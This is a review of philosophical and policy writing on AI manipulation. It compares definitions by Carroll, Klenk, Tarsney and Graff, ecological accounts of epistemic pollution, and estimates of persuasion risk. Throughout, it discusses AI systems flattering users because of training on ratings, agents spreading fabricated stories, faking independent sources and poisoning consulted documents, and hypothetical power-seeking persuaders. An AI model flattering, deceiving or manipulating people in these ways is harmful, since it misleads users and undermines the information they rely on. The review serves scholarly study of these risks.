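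Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying this definition means estimating what would otherwise have happened. Her condition beforehand is a poor guide, because people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers have tried to estimate how preferences would have shifted without the system, but they have to choose what "without" means, since the person might have used a rival chatbot, asked a friend or done nothing. Other researchers avoid judging harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. A program that chooses maths exercises for students would then count as manipulative, even though it has to change what they believe to be useful.

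Carroll and colleagues conclude that companies and governments should act without waiting for an agreed definition of manipulation. They recommend making audits easier, removing incentives to build manipulative systems and helping users understand how the systems work.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. An estate agent may fill a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and the buyers may know exactly why. Some websites make a subscription easy to start and exhausting to cancel, and customers trying to leave know it. People also make many sensible decisions through mental processes they do not notice, without being manipulated. Klenk objects on moral grounds too: if exposing manipulation were enough to end it, governments might tell the public to be more alert when they ought to be regulating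 the manipulators.

On Klenk's own account, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the manipulator did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. An honest adviser might show Ruth a chart because it makes the café's costs clear, while a manipulator might show her the same chart because charts bring in investors. Klenk compares this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Klenk first called the manipulator's attitude carelessness, but changed the term to indifference because manipulators often plan with great care.

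Klenk's view casts doubt on the classifiers that El-Sayed and colleagues recommend for detecting manipulative text. "You promised to give it to me!" could be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, and Klenk thinks nobody can tell which without knowing why the speaker chose those words.

Manipulation does not require a conscious aim. Some software tests several versions of a web page and automatically installs the one that sells most. If that version contains a trick, the site's owner may have manipulated customers without intending to. Klenk extends this idea to automated systems by looking at the function of each feature. For Klenk, a "watch next video" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to help them decide what to watch. He treated chatbots optimised for influence as a future possibility, but training on ratings already comes close because it selects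 replies that win approval.

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons. This comparison would require a clear standard for giving reasons well, which he leaves for later research. He also admits that the account may be too broad. A model trained to predict text was not built to reveal reasons, so even its sound advice might count as manipulation.

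### Being manipulated without a manipulator

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk argues that a person can be the victim of manipulation even if nobody manipulated her. It depends on whether an injustice explains her behaviour. In Shakespeare's play, Iago's scheming convinces Othello that his wife has been unfaithful. If a bad dream had convinced him instead, his belief would have been tragic but not manipulated. If his wife really had been unfaithful, his belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how he came to hold it.

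The injustice has to explain the behaviour in the right way. A hostage locked in a cellar with a piano may come to love playing it, but Klenk does not count this love as manipulated, because she would probably have developed it if she had spent the same time with a piano in freedom.

Technology can manipulate people without having intentions, because an injustice does not always need someone to commit it. One of Klenk's examples is a set of underpasses built too low for the vehicles that some citizens would take to the beach. Calling this manipulation stretches the word a long way, because the underpasses restrict where people can go without affecting how they think. The account fits a chatbot better, but whether the chatbot manipulates its users then depends largely on what they are entitled to. If Ruth has a right to a frank answer, the flattery wrongs her and may explain her investment.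 Klenk assumes for the sake of argument that people are entitled to truth, but leaves that question to a theory of justice.

### A design agenda

Klenk wants these definitions to guide how companies build generative AI, and proposes three stages of work, which designers would repeat as they learned more. In the first stage, they would choose a definition of manipulation based on whether it covers every real case and nothing else, and perhaps also on whether it is workable. The choice affects the product because a designer who thinks that manipulation must be hidden may add a disclaimer, which would do nothing about open pressure.

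In the second stage, researchers would ask users and other affected people what they regard as manipulation. Their answers would inform the definition but could not settle it, because a successful manipulator might change people's minds about what counts as manipulation. In the third stage, designers would turn the definition into technical requirements and monitor the system after release. They could train the system on human judgments of which replies are manipulative, but Klenk warns that people do not reliably spot manipulation.

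### A stricter standard for machines

Tarsney would hold AI to a higher standard than people. A car maker may advertise that its car won a safety award without mentioning that a more credible organisation gave an award to a rival. Society can tolerate this because buyers expect it, and because people are similar enough in ability that nobody gains too much power over others by telling selective truths. AI could upset that balance by producing persuasive text in far greater quantities and perhaps of higher quality. People may also come to trust it blindly. Tarsney, for example, relies so heavily on navigation apps that one could easily send him past a particular restaurant.

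Tarsney's standard depends on what a person would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has been shown all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. He does not assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could roughly reproduce them with real people, and so that no company or regulator has to decide what is rational or good for her.

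A statement is deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from the ones she would endorse under these conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices. Suppose a buyer wonders whether the advertised car is safer than its rival, and would put the probability at 30% after reading everything about both. If *p* is her estimate before the advertisement, *p′* her estimate afterwards and *q* the informed estimate, the advertisement deceives her when |*p′* − *q*| > |*p* − *q*|. The figures below are invented.

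| Estimate before | Estimate after | Distance from 30% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | Grows from 20 to 40 points | Deceptive |
| 10% | 25% | Shrinks from 20 to 5 points | Not deceptive |
| 10% | 60% | Grows from 20 to 30 points | Deceptive, because it moves her too far in the right direction |

The same true sentence can therefore deceive one buyer and help another. Whether it is also manipulative depends on the purchase. Suppose the buyer would have chosen the rival, but the advertisement leads her to buy the advertised car. The advertisement is manipulative if she would think that the worse choice after reading everything. If she would still prefer the advertised car because it is cheaper, the advertisement has deceived her about safety without manipulating her purchase.

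Tarsney objects to requiring even "as if" intent, because a system's behaviour may fit no coherent set of aims and still push people consistently in one direction. Like Klenk, he rejects the requirement that manipulation be covert, since people often know that advertisements and political messages are meant to manipulate them. His own definition has a different weakness, because it depends only on what people end up choosing. A lie does not count as manipulative if it leads someone to the choice she would have made with full information, although Susser and colleagues would say that the lie wrongs her.

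### Tarsney's protections

The most direct way to apply the standard would be to compare what people choose before using a model, after using it and under semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work per model, and companies can cheaply produce many variants of each one. He therefore proposes defensive systems, which are AI models that check what other models write and add missing context. In the car example, a defensive system would mention the rival's award. Developers could train such a system by rewarding comments that bring people closer to the conclusions others reached after long study. The system could also flag models or organisations that repeatedly mislead people.

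Some laws already require companies to disclose that a bot wrote something. Tarsney would add three requirements:

- **"Which bot?"** The text would identify the exact version of the model, so that readers and defensive systems could learn which versions mislead.
- **"What prompt?"** The text would carry a record of the instructions behind it, which would show whether someone asked the model to mislead.
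- **"Original output"** The text would carry the model's full, unedited answer, so that a campaign could not quote it selectively.

A code on each message could link to these records. Enforcement would be practical if a few companies ran all the powerful models and kept logs, but much harder if anyone could download one. The defensive systems would also need to be accurate and politically neutral, especially if the law made them compulsory.

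Tarsney thinks defensive systems could help even against more capable AI agents with goals of their own. It is generally easier to lead people towards conclusions they would reach with full information than away from them, and a liar has to keep a story consistent. But he concedes that a capable agent might need to deceive people only once or twice to do great damage.

### Negligence instead of manipulation

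Graff thinks that trying to show manipulation distracts from what is wrong with these systems. On his "autonomy risk view", an online influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk, whoever exerts it could refrain, and nothing outweighs the wrong. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company's intentions do not matter. Similarly, someone who exposes people to asbestos has wronged them even if no one can prove it caused a particular cancer. Graff takes no position on whether to call the online influence manipulation.

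The "right to one's own reasons" in his title rests on two conditions for autonomy. First, a person must be able to act on good reasons, which she cannot do if a feed shows her false news or plays on an irrational fear. Second, her reasons must fit her wider commitments. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. A concert may be a good way to spend one evening, but if a feed repeatedly advertises concerts to her when she feels insecure, she may never learn French. A notice explaining why she saw the advertisement would help with the first condition but perhaps not with the second.

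Graff also criticises accounts on which an influence is manipulative if its effect on people helps to explain why it occurred, because usually nobody can explain why a complex neural network produced a particular output. Klenk's definition has the same problem, since it depends on why a system used one method and not another. Graff avoids the problem by asking what the company could have predicted, but he gives no precise test for when a risk becomes too great. He offers his examples as illustrations, not as proof that the harm is happening. He also wrote about social media feeds, so whether chatbots create a similar risk is a separate question.

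### The flattering chatbot

The four approaches lead to different verdicts on Ruth's investment in the café, depending on the details. Carroll and colleagues do not commit to a definition, so their column is based on what they write about intent, covertness and harm.

| Situation | Carroll and colleagues | Klenk | Tarsney | Graff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth does not know that the chatbot flatters people, and would have refused to invest if fully informed | Manipulation, if the system reliably uses praise to win ratings | Manipulation | Manipulation | Wrongful risk |
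| She knows how the flattery arose and accepts it, but it still sways her into investing | Persuasion | Manipulation | Manipulation | Smaller risk |
| She does not know, but would have invested even if fully informed | Depends on what counts as harm | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Wrongful risk |

The last row shows the deepest disagreement. Tarsney sees nothing wrong with a choice that Ruth would endorse after reading the café's accounts. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, holds that influence with a good aim can still use manipulative means. Ruth's case seems to support him, since the chatbot would have praised a bad café just as warmly. But a company testing its chatbot would find Tarsney's standard easier to apply, because it could at least measure what informed people choose.

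Ratings do not separate good advice from pleasing advice, and raters can be misled. Carroll and colleagues mention the suggestion that models sound authoritative when they are wrong because a confident tone won over raters. These problems weaken a reply the company might make, that users asked for flattery by rating it highly.

The approaches also differ on who is responsible. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, even if it makes sense to describe a system as having intentions. Klenk accepts that Ruth may be manipulated without anyone being fully to blame. He would still question those who built and deployed the chatbot, but cares more about their duty to prevent the next case. Tarsney defines manipulation without reference to blame, and his remedies give duties to developers, publishers and regulators. One of these remedies, a record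 of the prompt, would do little for Ruth, because the flattery came from training and the record would show only an innocent question about a café. A label naming the model would be more useful if testers had published how much that model flatters.

Graff's view gives the clearest grounds for blaming the company, provided the company knew or should have known about the risk. The first developer to train a chatbot on ratings might have had an excuse, but developers have less of one now that experiments have shown that training on user feedback can produce manipulative behaviour.

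## The ecological view: harm to the surroundings in which people form beliefs

The ecological approach judges AI by its effect on the surroundings in which people form beliefs. Suppose Ruth decides not to take a chatbot's word that her friend's café is a good investment. She reads reviews of the café, articles about the restaurant trade and a forum for small investors. Chatbots wrote much of what she finds. None of it is false, and nobody wrote it to influence her, but the reviews sound alike, the articles repeat one another, and she can't tell which of the writers have ever run a café. An assessor who examined these texts one at a time would find no manipulation, but by the ecological standard Ruth is worse off.

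### Why autonomy depends on surroundings

For Graff, autonomy requires that a person can act on good reasons, and Ruth gets most of her reasons from other people. Buzzell (2023) examines this dependence in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, a doctoral thesis from York University in Toronto about how democratic states should defend themselves against disinformation. The thesis draws on social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people learn from one another.

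People cannot check most of what they read, so they rely on their epistemic environment, meaning the sources, signals, habits and institutions that help them find out what is true. Buzzell argues that they have to trust most of this environment even when they distrust one part of it. Someone who doubts a website's claims still assumes that the page came from that website. She may also judge the site by the advertisements beside the text, without realising that the advertising system chose them based on her browsing history.

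One of Buzzell's examples is an app that shows short anonymous messages from people nearby. A student reads that somebody has smashed a glass door on campus. If the message is wrong, she has only gained a false belief about a door. But if the app generated the message for her alone, to send her past a shop that pays for passing customers, the failure is more serious, because she relied on the app to show her what kind of message she was reading.

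People's surroundings can also become less reliable even when nobody says anything false. In early 2023 Twitter changed its policy on the symbol that marked verified accounts. Months later, some readers still trusted marked accounts based on the symbol's old meaning, so their habit had become unreliable. Those who learned of the change had a reason to doubt the site's other signals, since these might also change without warning.

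*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a person's relationships with other people, places and tools make up the self, so autonomy cannot mean deciding independently of them. The ecological view requires only that Ruth's power to resist a sales pitch depends partly on her surroundings, where she can look things up and ask people who know. If that becomes harder, she will be easier to manipulate next time.

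### Pollution, ecosystems and affordances

Writers on AI use the word "ecological" in several senses. Buzzell treats the epistemic environment as a shared resource that people can pollute, like a river. Earlier philosophers had used the phrase "epistemic pollution". Levy applied it to misleading signs of expertise, which make genuine signs less reliable. Ryan proposed a remedy modelled on public registers of polluters.

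*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, 2026) instead treats people and AI systems as members of one knowledge ecosystem. It defines an epistemic AI agent as a system that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and changes what others can know. Such agents might act as scientists, journalists or teachers, or as archivists who decide which records stay easy to find. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. One model might write reviews of the café, another summarise them for Ruth, and a third learn from both.

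Another sense of "ecological" comes from ecological psychology. The psychologist James J. Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an object offers a particular creature. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting to an adult, but not to a small child. *Locating the Ethics of ChatGPT* (Stahl, 2025) uses the idea to explain why the same chatbot may ease one person's loneliness and deepen another's. On this account, whether a chatbot is good or bad depends on its relationship with its user, which depends in turn on the wider setting, just as a bicycle affords travel on a road but not in a swamp. In Ruth's case, a chat window that gives a single confident answer encourages her to stop looking, while a page of search results encourages her to compare.

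Tamari (2023), in *What's my model inside of?*, applies ecological psychology both to language models and to the places where people read online. In this view, thinking depends heavily on surroundings. A baseball fielder, for example, reaches a ball by moving so that his gaze on it stays steady, rather than by calculating its path. Tamari therefore suggests that polarisation and misinformation may come partly from the design of social media and not only from the minds of users. As an alternative, he proposes a decentralised network in which people, with help from AI, annotate information for one another.

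These senses are compatible, but they point to different remedies. People who see the problem as pollution will want to limit what enters the environment. Those who see the environment as an ecosystem will want standards for the AI systems in it, and those who focus on affordances will want to change the design of the chatbot or website.

### How a signal loses its value

Readers who cannot judge a claim often judge its author instead, partly by how well the author writes. Schiller and colleagues point out that sounding coherent on a subject used to take at least some knowledge of it. Generative AI now lets people sound coherent without that knowledge.

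In an invented example, 1,000 authors each publish one article about running a café, and 600 of them are informed. Before AI, 90% of the informed authors write fluently, but only 20% of the uninformed ones do. AI then lets 90% of the uninformed authors write fluently too.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent articles by informed authors | 540 | 540 |
| Fluent articles by other authors | 80 | 360 |
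| Chance that a fluent article has an informed author | 540 ÷ 620 = 87% | 540 ÷ 900 = 60% |
| Chance that a clumsy article has an informed author | 60 ÷ 380 = 16% | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% |

Before AI, informed authors were four and a half times as likely as uninformed ones to write fluently, so fluency was good evidence that an author was informed. With AI, both groups are equally likely to write fluently. The chance that an author is informed is now 60% whether the article is fluent or clumsy, the same as Ruth would have guessed without reading it. If she keeps trusting fluent articles, 40% of the articles she trusts will be by uninformed authors, up from 13%. Yet the 280 uninformed authors who now write fluently may have done nothing worse than ask a chatbot to tidy their prose.

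The example holds the number of articles fixed, but AI also makes writing faster. If the uninformed authors published three articles each, only a third of the fluent articles would come from informed authors. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) calls it an "epistemic flood" when plausible text is far easier to produce than to check. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of American news articles, but the estimate does not measure how many of them misled anyone.

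The example also assumes that AI improves people's writing but not their knowledge. A chatbot that corrected the uninformed authors' mistakes would do some good. The old signal was also unfair to the 60 informed authors who wrote clumsily, some perhaps in a second language. Readers have lost and gained such signals before. Buzzell notes that a formal style took effort before automatic correction, and that an odd personal style can now suggest a human author. The damage therefore depends partly on whether readers find new signals as quickly as the old ones stop working.

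Fluent text may discourage people from checking what they read. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "Epistemia" to describe a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that the traits that make chatbots useful may also get past the mental checks people apply to what others tell them. Chatbots could then bypass reason without deception, but this is still a hypothesis.

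### When a change counts as pollution

Buzzell points out that text is not pollution merely because it is unwelcome. Nothing is a pollutant in itself, since much depends on the amount and on what it affects. Honeybees find flowers by scent, and nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust can alter the scent until the bees no longer recognise it. Buzzell uses this case to develop four conditions for pollution. The last column of the table shows how they apply to fluent text.

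| Condition | Diesel exhaust | Fluent text from AI |
|---|---|---|
| The substance, or the amount of it, is new to the environment, usually because of human activity | Engines release nitrogen oxides | Uninformed authors can produce fluent text cheaply |
| Above some level it does significant harm | Bees fail to find flowers | Readers fail to pick out informed authors |
| The harm is widespread enough to threaten a larger interest | Bees, plants and whatever depends on them decline | The public loses a cheap guide to expertise and finds no substitute |
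| A contributor adds enough to justify making it change | A government limits emissions | A government sets duties for large publishers or AI companies |

The last condition is difficult because the harm accumulates. Buzzell borrows an argument from the philosopher Joel Feinberg about a truck whose exhaust pushes pollution just over the harmful level. Feinberg argues that the driver deserves no special punishment, because everyone else's pollution had already brought the total close to that level. He concludes that society needs rules, agreed in advance, about how much risk to accept and who may add to it. By the same reasoning, it makes little sense to blame any one of the 280 authors. Graff's view, by contrast, works best when a single company creates a predictable risk.

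### The risks Marchal and colleagues foresee

Marchal and colleagues consider what might happen as AI systems become more independent and more closely involved in producing knowledge. Like Prunkl, they worry about the loss of skill, and they add that a chatbot that answers questions before a user thinks of them might weaken her curiosity. A highly personalised system might also find answers for her so quickly that she misses the chance discoveries people make while searching. Attackers can plant false information in the documents a model consults, which could cause physical harm if, say, a blind person relied on the model for directions.

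Other risks come from AI systems that learn from one another. In one scenario, an agent preparing a report on market sentiment finds a fictional story on social media about a company's collapse. It reports the story as news, and other systems spread it. Agents could also make one claim seem to come from several independent sources, or trade on a false prediction until the market appeared to confirm it. The usual advice to check a second source would not help in these cases.

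The volume of material might then force people to rely on AI to check what AI had written. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a worse result, "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people stop trying to find out what is true because checking has become too hard. Marchal and colleagues also fear that if most people consult models with similar training, everyone will frame problems and weigh evidence in the same few ways.

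Much of this has been predicted but not observed, and Marchal and colleagues list benefits as well as risks. An AI agent could sit in on Ruth's meeting with a financial adviser, explain the jargon, check the advice for conflicts of interest and suggest questions. Whether AI damages or repairs the surroundings in which people form beliefs would depend on how companies design it and who controls it.

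### How chatbots may train their users

Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, examines how giving orders to chatbots might change the people who give them. Language models learned from human conversation, and Rini expects them to train people in turn as they take up a growing share of people's conversations. She follows Kant in understanding autonomy as governing one's choices by reasons.

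Rini's argument begins with the psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched Swiss children playing marbles. Children who helped make and maintain the rules followed them better than those who saw the rules as somebody else's. Piaget concluded that autonomy grows between people who exchange demands and reasons as equals. Rini also takes from him the point that authority is bad for the person who holds it. A parent who only gives orders never has to justify them, so her whims go unchecked and her self-control weakens. Raising young children therefore puts parents' own autonomy at risk, and parents can escape this risk by treating their children more and more as equals.

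Rini thinks chatbots pose the same danger, but companies have a commercial reason to keep them obliging. Chatbots apologise and withdraw correct answers when a user objects, and they almost never call a question stupid. Years of such conversations might leave a user less able to govern herself, even if every answer were accurate and no company wanted to influence her.

Rini's remedy is to treat chatbots, at least sometimes, as if they were autonomous, by asking for their opinions, inviting disagreement and taking their arguments seriously. She believes chatbots are mindless, so this is purely for the user's benefit. Kant similarly argued that people should be kind to dogs because cruelty to animals makes people callous towards one another, though Rini rejects his view that dogs themselves do not matter.

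This advice conflicts with that of El-Sayed and colleagues, who think that attributing human traits to chatbots can lead to manipulation. Rini accepts that powerful organisations will use chatbots to manipulate people, and that taking a chatbot seriously makes a person a target, but she argues that a target need not become a victim. A customer can treat a car salesman as a reasoning person and still be on her guard, and if she keeps asking for reasons, his bad motives should come out. The experiment with sponsored books gives reason to doubt this, since most of the people the chatbot steered reported no bias. But nobody had told them to challenge the chatbot, so the experiment does not test Rini's advice directly. Rini also offers no measurements to show that giving orders to chatbots weakens self-control, and bases her case on an analogy with parents and children.

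### The evidence for a gradual decline

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by thirty researchers, identifies three main ways AI could weaken a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The first is persuasion and manipulation, including the unintended kind that comes from sycophancy. The second is cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do mental work. The third is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems, or several AI systems, learn from one another's output and draw on a narrowing range of ideas. Yang and colleagues conclude that these loops are already making ideas more alike and may later split people into groups with little in common.

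They also think the three probably strengthen one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking claims for herself should be easier to persuade, and if she repeats a chatbot's claim online, later models may learn from it. The ecological view therefore treats manipulation as one part of a larger problem. Yang and colleagues add that AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier tool, but will not do so by default.

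The evidence on offloading shows how hard it is to establish such a decline. In one survey, Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more frequently scored lower on measures of critical thinking. But the survey covered only one point in time and relied on participants' own reports of how much they used AI. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, people who already differed in skill or motivation may have used the tools differently.

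Randomised trials avoid this problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of them, in which help from AI made people less persistent and made them perform worse when they later worked without it. The trials support the claim that AI causes some loss of independent ability, but they are far from showing a lasting decline across society.

History gives some reason to expect people to adapt instead. *Position* (2026) notes that writing, numeracy and computers often led people to reorganise their mental work and specialise, without a general loss of ability. But those tools mostly left interpretation and checking to people, while generative AI can also weigh evidence and recommend what to do. On this account, the danger is that people will hand over judgment without developing new habits to protect it.

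The growing similarity of ideas may have benefits too. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that when AI turns specialised information into a standard form, it connects fields that previously had little contact. A biologist might find a useful method in economics because a model has described both fields in the same terms. Measuring how similar people's ideas have become would not show whether this gain outweighs the loss of variety.

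### Repairing the environment

Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to earn trust in three ways. The first is competence. Besides getting facts right, an agent should separate established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, explain why experts disagree, and keep its knowledge consistent as the world changes. For example, if it learns that there is a new pope, it should also update what it reports about the Catholic Church's views.

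Agents should also be falsifiable, meaning that people can find out when an agent is wrong. If Ruth asked, such an agent would list its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources and state what would change its conclusion. It might write that the café looks profitable only if the rent stays below a certain figure, which she could then check. However, a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its answer. Long explanations can also lead people to trust a system more without examining it. Finally, Marchal and colleagues want agents to behave honestly, admit the limits of their knowledge and look for evidence against their own conclusions.

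People trust human experts partly because of institutions such as peer review, so better agents alone would not be enough. Marchal and colleagues therefore propose secure credentials for AI agents, and provenance records that show who made a piece of content, with what tool and on whose authority. Tarsney's labels would do something similar for single messages, but these records would follow information as it passed from one agent to another. The records would show where a claim came from but would not show whether it is true. If only some companies adopted them, people could also cast doubt on a genuine photograph because it lacked one.

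Marchal and colleagues suggest "knowledge sanctuaries" as a source of truth that does not depend on AI. Groups of libraries, universities and heritage organisations would maintain these protected collections of human-checked basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge. A sanctuary could help to stop the false story about the company from becoming accepted history, though it would be too slow to stop the first rumour. Marchal and colleagues also recommend supporting journalists, librarians and teachers, teaching people to question AI, and displaying how certain a claim is. They suggest that a chatbot could ask a student what she thinks of her notes before offering to turn them into an essay.

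Buzzell would put less effort into filtering harmful material and more into changing the conditions that produce it. His model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It reduced demand for the damaging chemicals as well as supply, and set different requirements for richer and poorer economies. Someone taking a similar approach to café reviews might ask why websites profit from publishing so many, instead of trying to find and delete each one a chatbot wrote.

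### Measurement, authority and censorship

A critic may object that nobody can tell whether an epistemic environment is healthy, and Marchal and colleagues largely agree. A loss of skill may take years to appear, there is no accepted measure of a society's epistemic health, and models change so fast that a long study may describe systems nobody uses any more.

Researchers can still measure parts of the problem. They could test every year how well readers distinguish informed authors from others, to see whether a signal like fluency is becoming less reliable. Marchal and colleagues suggest following users over long periods and tracking changes in shared sources of knowledge after companies release a new agent. They also suggest simulating social networks of AI agents before release to see, for instance, whether the agents notice and correct an attempt to erase evidence of a historical event.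 A simulation would be quicker than a long study, but it could not show how real people would respond.

Even with good measurements, someone would have to decide what counts as healthy. People disagree about how far free speech should extend, and standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures. Marchal and colleagues suggest that people might at least agree on procedures. On their view, the systems that organise knowledge should be transparent and open to revision, and no single company should own them. Buzzell bases the standard on what people depend on, and expects any answer to be tentative and to need continuing public debate. A regulator using this approach could require a verification symbol to mean what readers think it means without deciding which accounts are right, but would find it harder to stay neutral about what belongs in a knowledge sanctuary.

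The comparison with pollution may also encourage censorship, since the obvious response to a pollutant is to remove it. Buzzell recognises this danger. Hostile states' attempts to spread distrust can be hard to tell apart from the legitimate scepticism and ordinary disagreement that a democracy needs. He therefore requires that any intervention protect a real public good and that there be reason to think it will work. Dealing with causes also avoids judging each message, although Buzzell admits that it may sometimes interfere more than filtering does.

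Marchal and colleagues would leave most choices to users. An agent could explain the flat Earth theory to someone who wants to explore it and supply the scientific context. It would refuse only things like incitement to violence or clear dangers to public health. Marchal and colleagues also imagine a market in which people choose between independently tested models that challenge them to different degrees. But people may prefer models that agree with them, and companies that earn money by keeping users have little reason to sell anything else.

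Provenance records pose a different threat to free expression. If readers can trace an article to its author, a government may be able to do the same, so a system meant to protect the epistemic environment could discourage people from contributing to it. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge the risk of surveillance and ask designers to put individual rights first, but do not settle how much anonymity a trustworthy system could allow.

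## How large the danger is: the warnings and the doubts

How much harm AI will do through manipulation depends on how far it can change what people believe and do. A definition of manipulation doesn't settle this, because a chatbot can wrong someone by manipulating them even if they lose nothing by it. Some writers fear that AI could make dictatorships permanent or leave whole societies unable to reason together. Others think people are so hard to persuade that AI will make little difference.

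### A profitable skill that is easy to train

Barnes (2021) argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* that if people spent much of their time with chatbots that acted as companions, tutors or therapists, whoever controlled the chatbots could shift opinion on a large scale. Barnes acknowledges that advertisements, canvassers and propaganda rarely change anyone's mind in a few minutes. Friends and partners probably have much more influence because they spend so much time with a person. Campaigns cannot provide every voter with a friend, but AI could remove that limit. The chatbots would need only as much influence as a charismatic husband or wife, rather than superhuman skill.

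Barnes expects companies to build such systems because lifelike characters sell as entertainment and advertisers spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Persuasion is also easier to train for than correct explanation, because developers can ask people whether a chatbot persuaded them but need experts to check whether its explanations are correct. By Barnes's estimate, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Even a company that wanted only satisfied customers might make its chatbot sycophantic by training it on their feedback.

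The worst harms would come from competition between ideologies. Barnes thinks religions and political movements succeed partly by working hard to convert outsiders and keep members. At present they pass on their ideas imperfectly, even to members' children, and false ideas lose some ground because they are false. Persuasive AI could weaken both limits. Families might then use only AI that shared their beliefs, for fear that a rival system would manipulate them. Society could split into groups unable to cooperate, or an authoritarian state could become permanent. Either way, people would lose much of their ability to reconsider their values together. Barnes suspects this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

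Barnes treats persuasive AI as a separate danger only if it arrives at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. Once AI can plan this way, Barnes would worry more about systems that seek power for themselves and use persuasion as one of their tools. The table gives Barnes's estimates of the chance that each kind of persuader will be technically possible at least a year before then.

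| System | Test | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | A person knows that the AI may lie and fake evidence. After talking to it for as long as she likes, she has an even chance of trusting it above other sources for the next few days. | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, she has an even chance of an emotional bond with the AI, which affects her opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. | 30% |
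| Assistant | She has an even chance of preferring its advice to her friends' on matters she cannot check, and she lets it filter her news. | 30% |

Barnes calls these "very made-up numbers" and estimates that the whole danger is perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems with harmful goals of their own.

The argument is weakest where it moves from influencing individuals to entrenching ideologies. Barnes notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, so something keeps political loyalties stable. The views people report just after a conversation may not last or affect what they do, so they are a poor guide for training a system to convert people. Chatbot owners would also have to want to spread an ideology, and a company with customers of every opinion might prefer its chatbot to avoid politics.

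### Better tools for existing propagandists

A commenter on *Risks from AI persuasion* thought Barnes had concentrated on exotic possibilities. In the commenter's view, the danger does not require charming AI companions, or any AI more general than the language models of the time. Campaigns already test their messages on sample audiences, and recommendation algorithms already choose much of what people read. AI could improve both. It could also coach a human persuader by studying the target's past messages and suggesting what to write next, and one censor with AI assistants might do the work of hundreds.

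Access to these tools would also be unequal. Large movements have more money and data, and using the tools would bring them still more data. Their ideologies would spread at the expense of others and become more dogmatic. Small advantages could compound. If each believer in one idea wins over 10% more people than each believer in a rival, after ten rounds the first idea is gaining about 2.6 times as many new believers as the second (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). A society divided among a few dogmatic camps would be worse at noticing and solving its problems, including those AI creates.

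The size of the danger depends largely on how well propaganda already works. The commenter supposes that each weekly hour of it moves people two percentile points towards an ideology, and that AI doubles the effect. The two-point figure is only an illustration, and if propaganda has almost no effect, doubling that effect changes little. The argument also holds only if the tools improve faster than people's defences against them, and AI may improve those defences too.

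### Control by those who own the infrastructure

In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) are more concerned with who owns the systems. They quote the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who expects people to reach almost every program and database through a language model. The companies building these models have close ties to advertising, and the large platforms already hold detailed records of their users.

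Chaudhary and Penn describe four ways to use this position. A company could change the information environment as a whole, or have a chatbot persuade people directly, perhaps in the character of someone they trust. It could predict what someone is about to write and suggest words that favour its aims. It could also simulate whole groups of people and test messages on them. Chaudhary and Penn worry most about these methods being combined. Ruth's bank, for example, might simulate a thousand savers to find the message that sells the most bonds, give that message to its chatbot, and offer Ruth ready-made replies that all lead towards buying.

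Chaudhary and Penn's main evidence that such a system is possible is Cicero, an AI agent that Meta announced in 2022. It played the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them, about as well as people do. One part of Cicero chose a strategy, and a fairly small language model wrote messages to advance it. Chaudhary and Penn argue that a company could replace the goal of winning the game with that of getting a sale or a vote.

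They call the result "modulatory power", an idea from the media theorist David Savat. Under an older kind of power, people obey because they know someone may be watching. A modulatory system records people without their noticing, predicts what they will do, and steps in when they are undecided. Its control is "so subtle that it masquerades as choice", so it does not have to force anyone.

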